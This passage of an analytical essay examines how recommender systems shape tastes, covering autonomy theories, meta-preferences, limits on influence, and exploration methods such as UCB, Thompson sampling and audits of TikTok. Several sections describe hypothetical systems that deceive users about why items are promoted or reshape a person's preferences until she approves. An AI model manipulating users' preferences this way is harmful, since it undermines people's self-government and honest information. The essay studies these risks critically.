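A steady rise in enjoyment would count against the simple discovery models, in which only a person's estimate of her taste improves. The mere exposure effect would be awkward for Stigler and Becker's theory because it does not look much like an investment in skill. A determined defender could still say that the mind processes familiar things more easily and call this ease a kind of capital.

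Ruth's own testimony would not help much. She might sincerely say that she had always had it in her to love this music, but people can feel that way about an entirely new taste.

Under all three views, the main point about accuracy for a designer is that people may be predictable without knowing what they would like best. This may be true of someone who has never learned to appreciate choirs, as it was of the players who settled on bread in the invented-fruit experiment. The formation view adds that measuring her tastes more carefully may not reveal a best answer. If she could come to love either choirs or jazz, and would be glad of either, there may be no fact about her present tastes that makes one of them correct.

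### Friends, critics and shops

Other people have always influenced what we like. Brown calls people "recommended selves" because they become who they are partly through other people's suggestions. He imagines an unhappy lawyer who starts wanting to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in the law. Ruth owes her love of the choir to a friend's suggestion. Sameness is not new either. Mill complained in 1859 that people "now read the same things, listen to the same things".

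This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that outside influence is bad in itself, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that fitting someone's present tastes is not enough to show that an influence is good for her. Unlike a typical feed, Ruth's friend asked for ten evenings despite a bad first reaction, and could say what to listen for. Brown thinks recommendations help us most when we understand why we are getting them. But shops and radio stations have also pushed whatever sold, often without personalising it, so it is an open question whether recommenders do worse than what they replaced.

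### Systems that widen experience

An accurate recommender may also introduce people to things they would never have found, such as a choir that listeners with a history like Ruth's love at first hearing. In Netflix's experiment, two months of improvements led subscribers to play a slightly larger number of different titles.

Accurate recommendations aren't always narrow, and the argument should not depend on the assumption that they are. The difficult cases are things that people come to like slowly, because a system that accurately predicts the first response is then less likely to recommend them. A larger number of titles watched doesn't show whether a service handles those cases well, since Ruth could watch 1.2% more titles and enjoy all of them from the first minute.

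### The cost of exploring

Exploration takes time, and much of what people try turns out to be disappointing. Mill concedes that few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them. Stigler and Becker add that habit is often efficient. In their model of a shopper who looks for a good price and then keeps buying from the same seller, the best number of purchases between searches is:

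r = √(2C / (δp))

C is the cost of a search, p is the price she finds, and δ is the rate at which that price gets worse with each purchase. If a search costs as much as two purchases and the price worsens by 4% each time, she should search once every ten purchases. A similar rule may apply to Ruth's evenings. If her favourites go stale slowly and looking for new ones is tiring, she should mostly play her favourites but still look around now and then.

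All this is compatible with the argument, which doesn't specify how much she should explore. It only implies that she will undervalue exploring if she judges it entirely by what she likes now. Disappointments may also have some value. In *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Rushton quotes a passage in which Paul says that even choices that turn out badly reveal something about living with their consequences. That may console someone who regrets emigrating, though it is less of a consolation to someone who has watched a dull film.

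### Handing over the search

Ruth might say that she chose to let the service pick her music, as she might let a waiter pick the wine, because she would rather spend her energy on novels. Nobody has time to form a considered taste in everything, and Mill would not object to someone being led to good things "with his eyes open".

If Ruth really has decided this, it is a strong reply, and it defeats any claim that she ought to explore music for herself. It works less well if she has decided nothing and the next clip simply starts. Ruth would also normally check on a delegate by judging the results, but while her tastes are still forming, the results may be changing the standards she judges by.

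### Does the argument rule out advice?

The argument's point about accuracy is quite reasonable when applied to people, although the argument may seem to count against all teachers, librarians and parents, who also influence which tastes people form. A librarian who only gave a reader more of what she had just enjoyed would be accurate, but might not be a very good librarian.

The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised a similar problem in medicine, which Slovic discusses. Doctors are supposed to inform patients and then respect their preferences. But if a patient forms a preference while talking with the doctor, the doctor is helping to construct it. MacLean concludes that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which calls for more conversation. Mill similarly accepts custom as evidence of what other people have learned, as long as each person interprets it for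 herself.

By itself, the claim that a recommender closes off preferences would count against every suggestion Ruth accepts, since an evening she spends with the choir is one she can't spend on jazz. It is a fair complaint only if she would have valued the preferences she loses more than those she gains.

### What step 4 needs from evidence

The first two steps are plausible for unfamiliar things that people come to enjoy slowly, whether the change is described as a new taste or a new skill. The third step holds for tastes that people work to develop. These steps and the choir example are enough to show that predicting people's present preferences accurately does not prove that a recommender serves them well. Whether recommenders actually keep people from forming preferences they would have valued is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how recommenders select experiences in practice.

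Much of the existing evidence does not settle this. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* notes that several studies have found recommenders amplifying some genres and overlooking others. But recommendations can be biased even when everybody's preferences stay the same, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out. In 2022, Franklin and colleagues called for coordinated research on how AI systems change preferences.

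Researchers would need to know how many of people's first encounters with new things come from the recommender, what they would have tried without it, and whether they would have come to value those things. Researchers can't tell whether Ruth would have come to value choirs from the records of people who persevered with them, since most of those people probably persevered because they liked what they heard.

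A long randomised experiment could come closer. A music service could give some new subscribers a recommender fitted to their immediate responses, and give others the same recommender plus repeated chances to hear unfamiliar music. After a year or more, it would offer everyone the same selection, and independent researchers would ask how much they enjoyed each kind of music and whether they were glad to have the tastes they had. If the differences between the groups disappeared once everyone had the same selection, the recommender would have limited what people heard without a lasting effect on what they liked. If the second group had more tastes that they valued, and had not lost others they valued as much, that would be direct evidence that the first recommender had kept people from forming tastes they would have valued.

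## When a changed preference is a person's own

Suppose Ruth and Daniel use the same music service. A year ago both played mostly folk songs. Now two-thirds of what each of them plays is ambient music, slow electronic pieces without words, and the service suggested nearly all of it. Ruth is glad of the change and can explain it. She played a few long instrumentals, the service offered her more, and she listened closely until she could hear how the pieces develop. Daniel put the suggestions on while he worked. He now chooses ambient music on free evenings too, but he wishes he still had the patience for songs with words and doesn't know how his listening changed.

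Ruth and Daniel could have identical listening records, so a designer who measured only the size of the shift would treat them alike. Yet Ruth's new taste seems to be her own in a way that Daniel's is not. Philosophers discuss this difference as a question of autonomy, or self-government. Some think autonomy depends on a person's present attitude to her desires, and others on how she came to have them.

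### Wanting what one wants

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* gives the best-known account of the first kind. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, and Frankfurt is mainly interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want that desire to move him to act. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that such an addict can meaningfully call the force that moves him "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

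Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers have since adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Ruth's taste is her own by this test because she wants to have it. Daniel is a mild version of the unwilling addict.

Many listeners are probably closer to the wanton, because they have never considered whether they want the tastes they have. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) warns that recommenders may make this more common by giving users no occasion to consider which preferences they want to have. That would matter more for how someone spends her evenings than for which background music she prefers.

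Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account in the 1970s. He required that an autonomous person identify with her desires, and that nobody had manipulated her into doing so. He later dropped the requirement of identification and emphasised the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. Daniel is already asking this about his own taste, so on Dworkin's later view he may be autonomous even though he would rather not have it.

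The standard objection to hierarchical accounts is that they lead to a regress. Ruth's approval of her taste is itself a desire, and she may have picked it up from a magazine or the service. If her approval needs a third-order desire to approve it, that desire needs a fourth-order one, and so on. If her approval needs no further approval, it is unclear why her liking for ambient music needed any.

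In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson raised a further objection to Frankfurt's account. He argued that what counts is what a person values, not their second-order desires. But he later acknowledged that people may freely do something they do not think best, simply because it is fun.

Frankfurt later argued that a person can end the regress by making a decision. MIT OpenCourseWare's *frankfurt ii* describes how he compared this to checking a sum several times and finally committing to the answer, a commitment that "resounds endlessly" through any further checks. Ruth might likewise have thought about her taste enough to be confident that more thought would not change her mind.

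Frankfurt's answer explains why Ruth can stop asking, but it doesn't help with someone who is as confident as Ruth because others have thoroughly misled her.

### How the desire arose

In a well-known example by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working philosopher who developed her values over many years. Brainwashers secretly give her colleague Beth the same values overnight, and Beth wakes up endorsing them completely. If autonomy depends only on a person's present attitudes, Beth is as autonomous as Ann. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, note that defenders of such views usually accept this conclusion, which most people find hard to believe.

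Historical accounts avoid this problem by asking how a desire arose. In John Christman's 1991 version, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her ability to reflect must also have been intact. Beth fails this test if she would have objected to the brainwashing.

Ruth passes this test because she noticed what was happening and carried on. Daniel paid no attention, so his case depends on what he would have done if somebody had told him last spring that the music he worked to was gradually making songs with words seem tedious. By this test, the taste is his own if he would have kept listening, even though he now regrets it, but not if he would have switched the music off. The historical and hierarchical tests can therefore give different results for him.

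A historical account also has to specify which causes undermine autonomy. Everyone's tastes have causes they did not choose, such as their parents' records or the local radio station. Bonicalzi and colleagues report the objection that any line between these ordinary causes and the ones that undermine autonomy may be arbitrary. They add that, according to cognitive science research, people's surroundings influence even the behaviour that seems to define them, so requiring a self that is closed to outside influence would be naive.

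A stream of suggestions that Daniel could skip at any time looks more like radio than brainwashing. Deception would be a clearer problem. Suppose the service promoted ambient music because it paid lower royalties on it, but told listeners it had picked the tracks to suit their taste. Ruth might feel cheated and still love the music. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish between whether a person actually governs herself and whether others respect her right to make informed decisions. The service would have violated Ruth's right, but her taste could still be her own.

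### Wanting what is within reach

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes another way a preference can fail to be autonomous. A person may stop wanting something because she can't get it, without noticing the change, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference and distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to be content and from learning from experience. One way to tell adaptation from learning is to make the missing option available again. An adaptive preference tends to reverse, whereas someone who has tried both options and learned which she prefers will usually stay with her choice.

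The service could run this test by filling half of each neighbour's screen with new folk songs for a month. If Daniel went back to folk, that could mean he had lost interest in it only because it had stopped appearing. But it could also mean that his taste had never changed and he had been playing whatever appeared. Elster's idea also doesn't fully fit music services, because the neighbours could always search for folk songs.

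It fits better where people lack options. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences about work, care or obedience at face value when people formed them under unequal power. A woman who has never seen anyone like her in a senior job may not want one, and a jobs site that learns from her clicks will show her junior jobs. A historical test could easily miss this. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) calls it unclear whether the kind of oppression philosophers usually imagine stops people from reflecting altogether. If it does not, her preference might pass the test.

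Adapting is often sensible, though. Someone who can no longer climb mountains may come to love chess, and it would be odd to call that love a defect. Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference distinguishes them from sour grapes. Endorsement is again important here, but the person's appraisal may have adapted too.

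### Authenticity in two parts

Brown argues that authenticity has at least two dimensions. Volitional alignment, which he takes from Frankfurt, means acting on desires one endorses. Self-understanding means knowing enough about oneself to recognise those desires or form suitable ones. A person can do well on one dimension and badly on the other. Brown accepts that people partly create their desires, but thinks they still need to know what suits them, because it would be strange to remake oneself to suit pursuits one naturally avoids.

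He concludes that current recommenders foster volitional misalignment "by design", because they rely on behaviour, which does not reveal second-order desires. He supports this with an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song published in 2022, in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

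The experiment is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they want to, but weaker evidence about recommendations, because it did not separate their effect from the other attractions of a phone. "By design" also seems too strong. A system that can't detect second-order desires will frustrate them where they conflict with behaviour, as Daniel's do, but it can serve Ruth well by following what she plays.

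Brown judges the effect on self-understanding more favourably. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. Hao notices how much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people, which leads him to take more seriously a part of himself that had faded into the background. The journalist Ellie House had a similar experience with Netflix.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" in this way. Recommenders generalise from groups, and Doyle thinks that someone who defers to them about what she thinks or wants is no longer making up her own mind. Brown replies that Hao and House didn't defer to anything, because they used the recommendations to raise questions that they then had to answer for themselves.

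He takes a different problem more seriously. In another invented case, Farah thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and starts to avoid her relatives. But the system may be showing her these posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. An explanation such as "people like you enjoyed this" would not help her, because she needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her address.

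Ruth could be making Farah's mistake. If the service recommends ambient music to everyone who listens late at night, her story about the instrumentals is wrong. But she would still know, from listening, that she enjoys music that changes slowly. Daniel might also gain some self-understanding from his feed. If he noticed that it was almost all music for concentrating, he might realise how many of his evenings he spends working. He would then be more authentic in one respect, even if he still had a taste he did not want.

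Brown sees a tension between the two dimensions. If House had chosen everything in her feeds herself, she might never have seen the playlist that started her thinking. Designers who give users more control would therefore need to leave some room for suggestions users did not ask for.

### Variety whether or not people want it

Companies usually add variety to recommendations because people get bored without it. By that reasoning, a listener who is happy with sameness doesn't need variety. Golden and Danks argued in 2021 that TikTok has an obligation to show people new kinds of content, but they based this partly on evidence that its users value novelty. One can also argue that variety matters for a person's autonomy whether or not she likes it.

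Ruth's choices today affect the Ruth of ten years from now, who cannot affect her in return. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that children have a right to an open future, so parents should not close off basic opportunities, such as education, before a child can choose for herself. By extension, an adult's later self has a claim against her present one. A system that recommends only what resembles Ruth's past choices tends to preserve her present preferences and gives her fewer chances to revise them.

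The other part concerns the use of other people's data. Ruth may differ from the people whose listening histories resemble hers, and a system that offers her only what they chose treats her as a typical member of the group. The suggestions should differ from her own past choices to address the concern about time, and from the group's choices to address the concern about individuality.

Giving people variety they don't want may seem paternalistic. A defender can reply that every selection influences people, and that Ruth is free to ignore the unfamiliar items.

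The argument is weaker for music than for things like courses or jobs, where a narrow selection would be more serious. Feinberg's right to an open future protects opportunities that a person needs for almost any life, and a year of ambient music does not affect Ruth's education or health. The point about individuality is also incomplete, because adding the same random items to everyone's feed would not treat anyone as an individual.

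If both neighbours' screens are now full of ambient music, the argument applies equally to both. It is about what they can become next, so it doesn't explain why Ruth's present taste is her own and Daniel's isn't his. But it does affect how much weight her gladness deserves, because after a year of hearing little else she may have nothing recent to compare the music with.

### Asking what people want to want

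If endorsement matters and behaviour does not reveal it, a service could ask. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that recommenders learn people's preferences about their own preferences. They distinguish four cases:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Is happy with that preference | "Righteous pleasure" | "Righteous hatred" |
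| Is unhappy with that preference | "Guilty pleasure" | "Guilty hatred" |

Two researchers, Ruth and Daniel, both enjoy ambient music, but Ruth considers it a righteous pleasure and Daniel a guilty one. People also have wishes about their future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, and a system that never suggested mushrooms wouldn't help. People also care about how their preferences change, and generally welcome self-development but not manipulation.

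In the ideal version of the proposal, the service forecasts how a recommendation would change a person and asks for consent before making it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell people what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right. The forecast is the hard part because tastes can change gradually. Ambient music changed Daniel's taste over hundreds of plays, and a warning before any one of them would have seemed absurd.

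Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change her wish to be healthy. They admit that a recommender could set out to change meta-preferences too. Suppose the service gave Daniel's playlists titles about discipline and success until he was proud of his listening. He would no longer feel guilty about it, even though he played the same music, and he would say yes whenever the service asked for his consent. Preferences about meta-preferences could be changed in the same way, so a designer who relies on them faces the same regress as Frankfurt.

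Kanwal and Tran respond by using meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do to a person. They propose five. The system should not set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, and she should endorse the outcome afterwards. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out the false claim about royalties and taste. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. And it should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been:

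gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences with the system and under a baseline

sum of all the gaps ≤ B, and every gap ≤ δ

B is a total budget for influence and δ is the largest gap allowed at any time. Suppose the gap is the difference in the share of ambient music a listener would choose. If the gap over four months is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the total is 1.0. If it stays at zero for three months and then jumps to 0.4, the total is only 0.4. The abrupt change uses less of the budget, although Kanwal and Tran want to prevent rapid shifts. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap the monthly change in the gap.

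Even with that correction, this limit could not distinguish Ruth from Daniel, because their gaps are the same. The limit also depends on the choice of baseline.

### Three baselines, three wrong answers

A designer can judge a shift by how the person would have changed without the system, by what she endorsed before, or by what she endorses afterwards. By the first two standards, the two neighbours' shifts look equally suspect, because both would probably still be playing folk without the service and neither wanted to give it up a year ago. Only the third separates them and gives the expected result, because Ruth endorses the change and Daniel does not.

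Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined eight possible objectives for a system whose users' preferences change, including versions of all three baselines. They found that every one either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. A counterexample is available for each baseline:

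| Baseline | Case | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|
| How she would have changed without the system | A gambler whose interest in betting would have kept growing | Show her more betting |
| What he endorsed before | Charlie, who starts therapy with a chatbot while endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought | Encourage those patterns |
| What she endorses afterwards | Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily | Soothe her worries until she is content with fast food |

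Comparing what happens with and without the system is a reasonable way to limit manipulation, but Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that it is inadequate where people's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination, as in the gambler's case. It is also hard to say what "without the system" means. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues approximated it with random recommendations in their 2022 simulation. Ashton and Franklin criticise this comparison because it would penalise shifts that some people welcome. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor.

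Charlie might have come to question his way of thinking, but a system that serves his initial preferences has no incentive to let him. Such a system can even change a person and then disregard his new preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. By the standard of his original ambition, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

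Alice's case is the most troubling for anyone who relies on endorsement to decide whether a changed preference is a person's own, because she ends up truly satisfied even though her earlier self would be horrified. If only the later judgement counts, a system can succeed by changing the person until she approves.

One remedy, from Carroll and colleagues, is to require that a policy be unambiguously desirable, meaning that the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, both with their current preferences and with any they might develop. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them constantly if he came to believe them. Doing nothing is the only policy that meets the requirement, which seems right. But the requirement would probably also have ruled out recommending ambient music to Ruth, because a year ago she would have rated twelve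 months of it below twelve months of folk.

Bob's and Ruth's cases can have the same mathematical structure, in which the earlier self rates the new material badly and the later self rates it highly. Carroll and colleagues point out that describing an example differently can make the same influence seem desirable, even though the numbers stay the same. Ratings from before and after are therefore not enough to determine whether a changed preference is a person's own. The designer also needs to know how the change came about: whether the person had accurate information, could have noticed and resisted the influence, and has had a real chance to compare the new taste with the old one.

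A service could find out some of this by telling Ruth and Daniel honestly why it recommended ambient music, showing them both plenty of folk for a month, and only then asking whether they were glad their tastes had changed. Ruth's yes would be stronger evidence than it is now. Daniel might find he had lost less of his patience for songs than he feared.

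## How ranking systems can make room for exploration and serendipity

A month of folk songs would let Ruth and Daniel compare their new taste with their old one. Recommenders do show people things outside their usual range, but mostly because the system lacks data on many items and can get it only by showing those items to somebody.

### Three ways for a system to explore

Suppose the video service has one place left on Ruth's screen and must choose between a baking clip and a choral performance. She has finished 60 of the 100 baking clips it has shown her and 1 of the 4 choral performances. A system that only exploits past results would choose baking every time.

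The simplest alternative is to reserve some places for exploration. Engineers might fill one place in twenty with a random item from the catalogue, fill the rest with the highest-scoring items, and add Ruth's responses to the training data. This is easy to run but wasteful, because an item's chance of being picked at random stays the same no matter how often Ruth has abandoned it.

The upper confidence bound method (UCB) gives options with few trials the benefit of the doubt. In a common version, it adds a bonus to each option's success rate so far:

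upper bound = success rate + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the system has tried this option, t is the total number of trials across all options, and ln is the natural logarithm. The system shows the option with the highest bound, records the response and recalculates. Baking has a bound of 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 and choral music has 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77, so the system shows a choral clip. If Ruth finishes only 6 of the first 24 choral clips, choral music's bound falls to 0.88, below baking's 0.91, and the system shows baking again.

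Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. For each option, the system keeps a range of plausible success rates, which is wide when it has little data. It draws one rate at random from each range, shows the option with the higher draw, and updates that option's range after the response. With the usual starting assumptions, most draws for baking fall between 0.50 and 0.69, and most draws for choral music fall between 0.05 and 0.72. The choral draw is higher about 9% of the time. If choral music had 6 successes in 24 trials, its draw would be higher less than 1% of the time.

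A large service can't keep a separate tally for every viewer and every kind of video. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, describe a version of Thompson sampling that Google tested on a short-video platform with billions of users. The last layer of the model turns each pairing of a viewer and a video into a list of 128 numbers, φ. The system then draws a score for each candidate from a bell curve centred on the ordinary prediction, and ranks the candidates by these draws. The curve's width depends on:

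variance = σ² φ′ Σ⁻¹ φ

σ² is a noise setting, and Σ is a table that sums up the lists for all the pairings in the training data. If the new pairing resembles many earlier ones, the variance is small and the draw stays close to the prediction. If it resembles few of them, the video has a better chance of jumping up the list.

### Whose uncertainty counts

This formula has the same form as Della Lena and colleagues' formula for how precisely a person knows her own tastes. But here it uses the service's records, so it measures the uncertainty in the model's predictions of Ruth's responses. If the model can already predict her response to choirs with little uncertainty, the formula gives no reason to explore them with her, even if they are new to her.

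Su and colleagues found that their system's predictions were more uncertain for new and unpopular videos, but that the uncertainty hardly varied with how active the viewer was. The exploration therefore went mainly to videos that lacked an audience. A system designed to help Ruth learn about herself would explore differently, for example by showing her separately things she has only encountered together, or by sometimes letting her choose.

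The standard forms of UCB and Thompson sampling also assume that each option has a fixed success rate. A taste that grows with listening breaks this assumption. If Ruth abandons her first three choral clips, Thompson sampling will choose a choir for the next place only about 3% of the time, so she is unlikely to get the ten evenings of listening that might change her mind.

In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) separately measured what the system and its viewers gained from exploration in a four-week test on Facebook Watch, a video service. For each viewer, their method looked for creators she had never engaged with but whose audiences overlapped with those of creators she liked. Thompson sampling chose among these creators, and their videos made up about 6% of what people in the exploring groups saw. The researchers also trained two models on training sets of equal size, one with exploration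 data and one without. The table compares three groups with a control group that had neither the exploratory videos nor the model trained on exploration data.

| Group | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|
| Saw exploratory videos, model did not learn from them | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Saw none, but model learned from other people's responses | +0.28% | No significant change |
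| Saw exploratory videos, and model learned from them | No significant change | +3.50% |

A "strong connection" means someone engaged with the same creator several times within a set period. People in the second group benefited from other people's exploration, with no downside for themselves. Connections rose much more in the third group, which suggests that exploration helps viewers most when the system follows up on what it finds.

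It is less clear that people found new interests. Connections with creators they had not recently engaged with rose by only 0.85%, so most of the gain seems to have come from creators they already knew. The feedback loop may also account for some of the strong connections.

### Novelty, diversity and serendipity

Designers who want to widen what people see can aim for novelty, diversity or serendipity. An item is novel for Ruth if it is new to her. A list is diverse if its items differ from one another, which researchers often measure as the average distance between all pairs of items. For two mountaineering documentaries and an opera, the distance might be 0.1 between the documentaries and 0.9 between each documentary and the opera, which gives a diversity of 0.63. Serendipity is an unexpected encounter that Ruth finds valuable, so it depends on her reaction as well as on what the service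 shows her.

Recommendations can be novel or diverse without being serendipitous. A viewer who has watched three documentaries about K2 may find a fourth new but not surprising. A row of her old favourites from five genres is diverse but not novel. Ten unfamiliar programmes on ten subjects are both novel and diverse, but they aren't serendipitous if they all bore her.

A common way to make room for surprises is to re-rank the list after the model has made its predictions:

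score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × unexpectedness

Relevance is the predicted response, and unexpectedness might be an item's distance from everything Ruth has watched. Suppose item A, another mountaineering film, has a relevance of 0.9 and an unexpectedness of 0.1. Item B, a film about a bell foundry, has a relevance of 0.6 and an unexpectedness of 0.8.

| w | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
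| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A ranks first when w is below 0.3, and B ranks first when w is above it. Setting w, like setting the weights on likes and comments, requires a judgement, in this case about how much predicted enjoyment to give up for a surprise.

This method works well for the bell foundry, which Ruth will probably like at once, but it is much less useful for tastes that take time to develop. A choral performance with a relevance of 0.1 and an unexpectedness of 0.9 ranks above B only when w is above 0.83. At that setting, every other item with the same two scores also ranks above B, including those she would never come to like.

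Extra variety usually makes recommendations somewhat less relevant. In *Exploration on Demand* (2025), turning on an exploration feature lowered the average similarity within lists from 0.33 to 0.29 and raised unexpectedness from 0.66 to 0.71, but ordinary collaborative filtering still gave substantially more relevant recommendations. People probably also differ in how much novelty they want. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each person has a point beyond which more novelty makes the experience worse. If so, a single w for everyone would be too high for some people and too low for others.

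### How much TikTok explores

Outsiders can't see which items a feed shows as experiments, so they have to infer it from what people receive. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed viewing histories that TikTok users had requested from the company and donated. It labelled each of the first 1,000 videos in 220 people's histories as exploitation if the video met any of seven conditions. Two of the conditions were that the video shared a hashtag with one the person had liked among the previous 50, and that its creator had already appeared among those 50.

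A little over half of the videos counted as exploitation, but some matches occur by chance because many unrelated videos share hashtags. When Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled videos between people, 20% still counted, as did 31% of the videos shown to bots that behaved at random. Allowing for these chance matches, they estimate that TikTok was exploiting known interests in 30% to 50% of the videos.

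The remainder is not a good estimate of how much TikTok explores. The researchers labelled a video as exploration whenever they found no link to the person's past, so the category includes hits that TikTok shows to almost everyone, as well as videos on a favourite subject that happen to have different hashtags. The share of exploitation also varied between people, averaging 74% in the highest group and 31% in the lowest. People in the highest group liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the lowest, but some of that difference is automatic, because several of the conditions for counting a video as exploitation depend on likes.

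Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to reproduce this and other audits with bots in January and February 2025. They did not repeat the measurement on donated histories, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the estimate of 30% to 50%. But their experience suggests that such figures may not stay valid for long. The replication took about nine person-months, partly because the link to the 2024 study's code no longer worked and TikTok had changed its website. TikTok also banned five of the bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

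Some results had also changed. Two bots that behaved identically now received feeds with an average similarity of 10%, compared with 35% in an audit by Boeker and Urman a few years earlier, which might mean that TikTok had begun to explore more. Watch time had become the strongest influence on which videos came next, whereas the earlier studies had found that following an account mattered most. This second change may not be real. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the bots' data from TikTok, the likes and follows were missing for most accounts, so the recommender may never have used them.

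How varied people's viewing appears also depends on the length of the period measured. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) grouped videos by topic in viewing histories that averaged about 36,000 videos per person. On a single day, people spent much of their time on a few topics, but over six months their top five topics made up only 22% of their watch time. The paper attributes this to a system that exploits heavily each day and rotates the topics over time. New trends and changes in people's own interests could produce the same pattern.

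### Testing exploration at Google

Ordinary A/B tests tend to make exploration look bad. The people who see videos of uncertain appeal have a worse experience immediately, while any good video they discover soon spreads to the comparison group. Su and colleagues avoided this by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might explore 5% of the videos, while a comparison group receives videos only from a separate set.

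The exploring group had places reserved for new and little-watched videos. Once a video received a certain number of positive responses, it lost its reserved place and had to compete with the rest. The researchers counted how many videos went on to succeed without help.

| Positive responses after the special treatment ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
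| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration helped good videos find an audience, including some that became very popular. To test whether viewers benefit from having more such videos, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, as estimated by a model that predicts survey answers, fell further as the weeks went on. The drop was roughly proportional to the loss of successful videos.

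This is good evidence that people miss a larger catalogue when they lose it, but only indirect evidence that they benefit from the videos that exploration adds. The hidden videos were chosen at random, so they included established favourites as well as new discoveries. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that the benefit may level off once the catalogue is large enough.

Their test of Thompson sampling bears more directly on people's tastes. Over six weeks, users in the exploring group responded positively to 1.25% more topics than the comparison group, and the number of satisfied daily users gradually rose. The researchers suggest that people were discovering new interests, but also that viewers of short videos may simply like fresh content. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) similarly reports that people interacted with a growing range of topics during a live experiment, in which the recommender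 varied its suggestions to cover different reasons users might have come. In both cases, the researchers measured the effect while the system was still exploring, so the results don't show whether people would have kept their wider range after the exploration stopped.

### A broader row of films

An experiment on MovieLens followed people after the change had ended. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, first interviewed 17 active users. Of the 16 who discussed pigeonholing, 12 had felt that the site was doing it to them, but most of those who expressed an attitude were neutral about it, since a narrow list can be an efficient way to find something to watch.

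The researchers then divided 1,859 active users into two groups according to how varied their past ratings were. In each group, some people got a row of "Broad Recommendations" at the top of the home page, some got the row plus a slider with five levels of diversity, and the rest saw no change. To fill the row, the system sorted all films into 24 clusters by their tags and picked one film from each cluster for every page, choosing those with the highest predicted ratings. People who saw no change were also told that their recommendations might look different, so that any effect of the message would be the same for everyone. The experiment ran for six weeks from November 2022, and the researchers tracked people for another three months after removing the new features.

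The clearest effects were on people with narrow tastes who had the slider:

| Measure | With slider | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Logins per month, during the experiment | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Logins per month, afterwards | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Film pages viewed per session, afterwards | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Diversity of films rated, afterwards | 0.43 | 0.45 |

These people came back more often and looked at more films, even after the slider was gone. But the films they rated were no more varied than the comparison group's, so they seem to have browsed more without watching more widely. Among people with varied tastes, the broad row led to more ratings during the experiment but fewer wish list additions afterwards (0.52 per session, compared with 0.88). They may already have been finding variety on their own.

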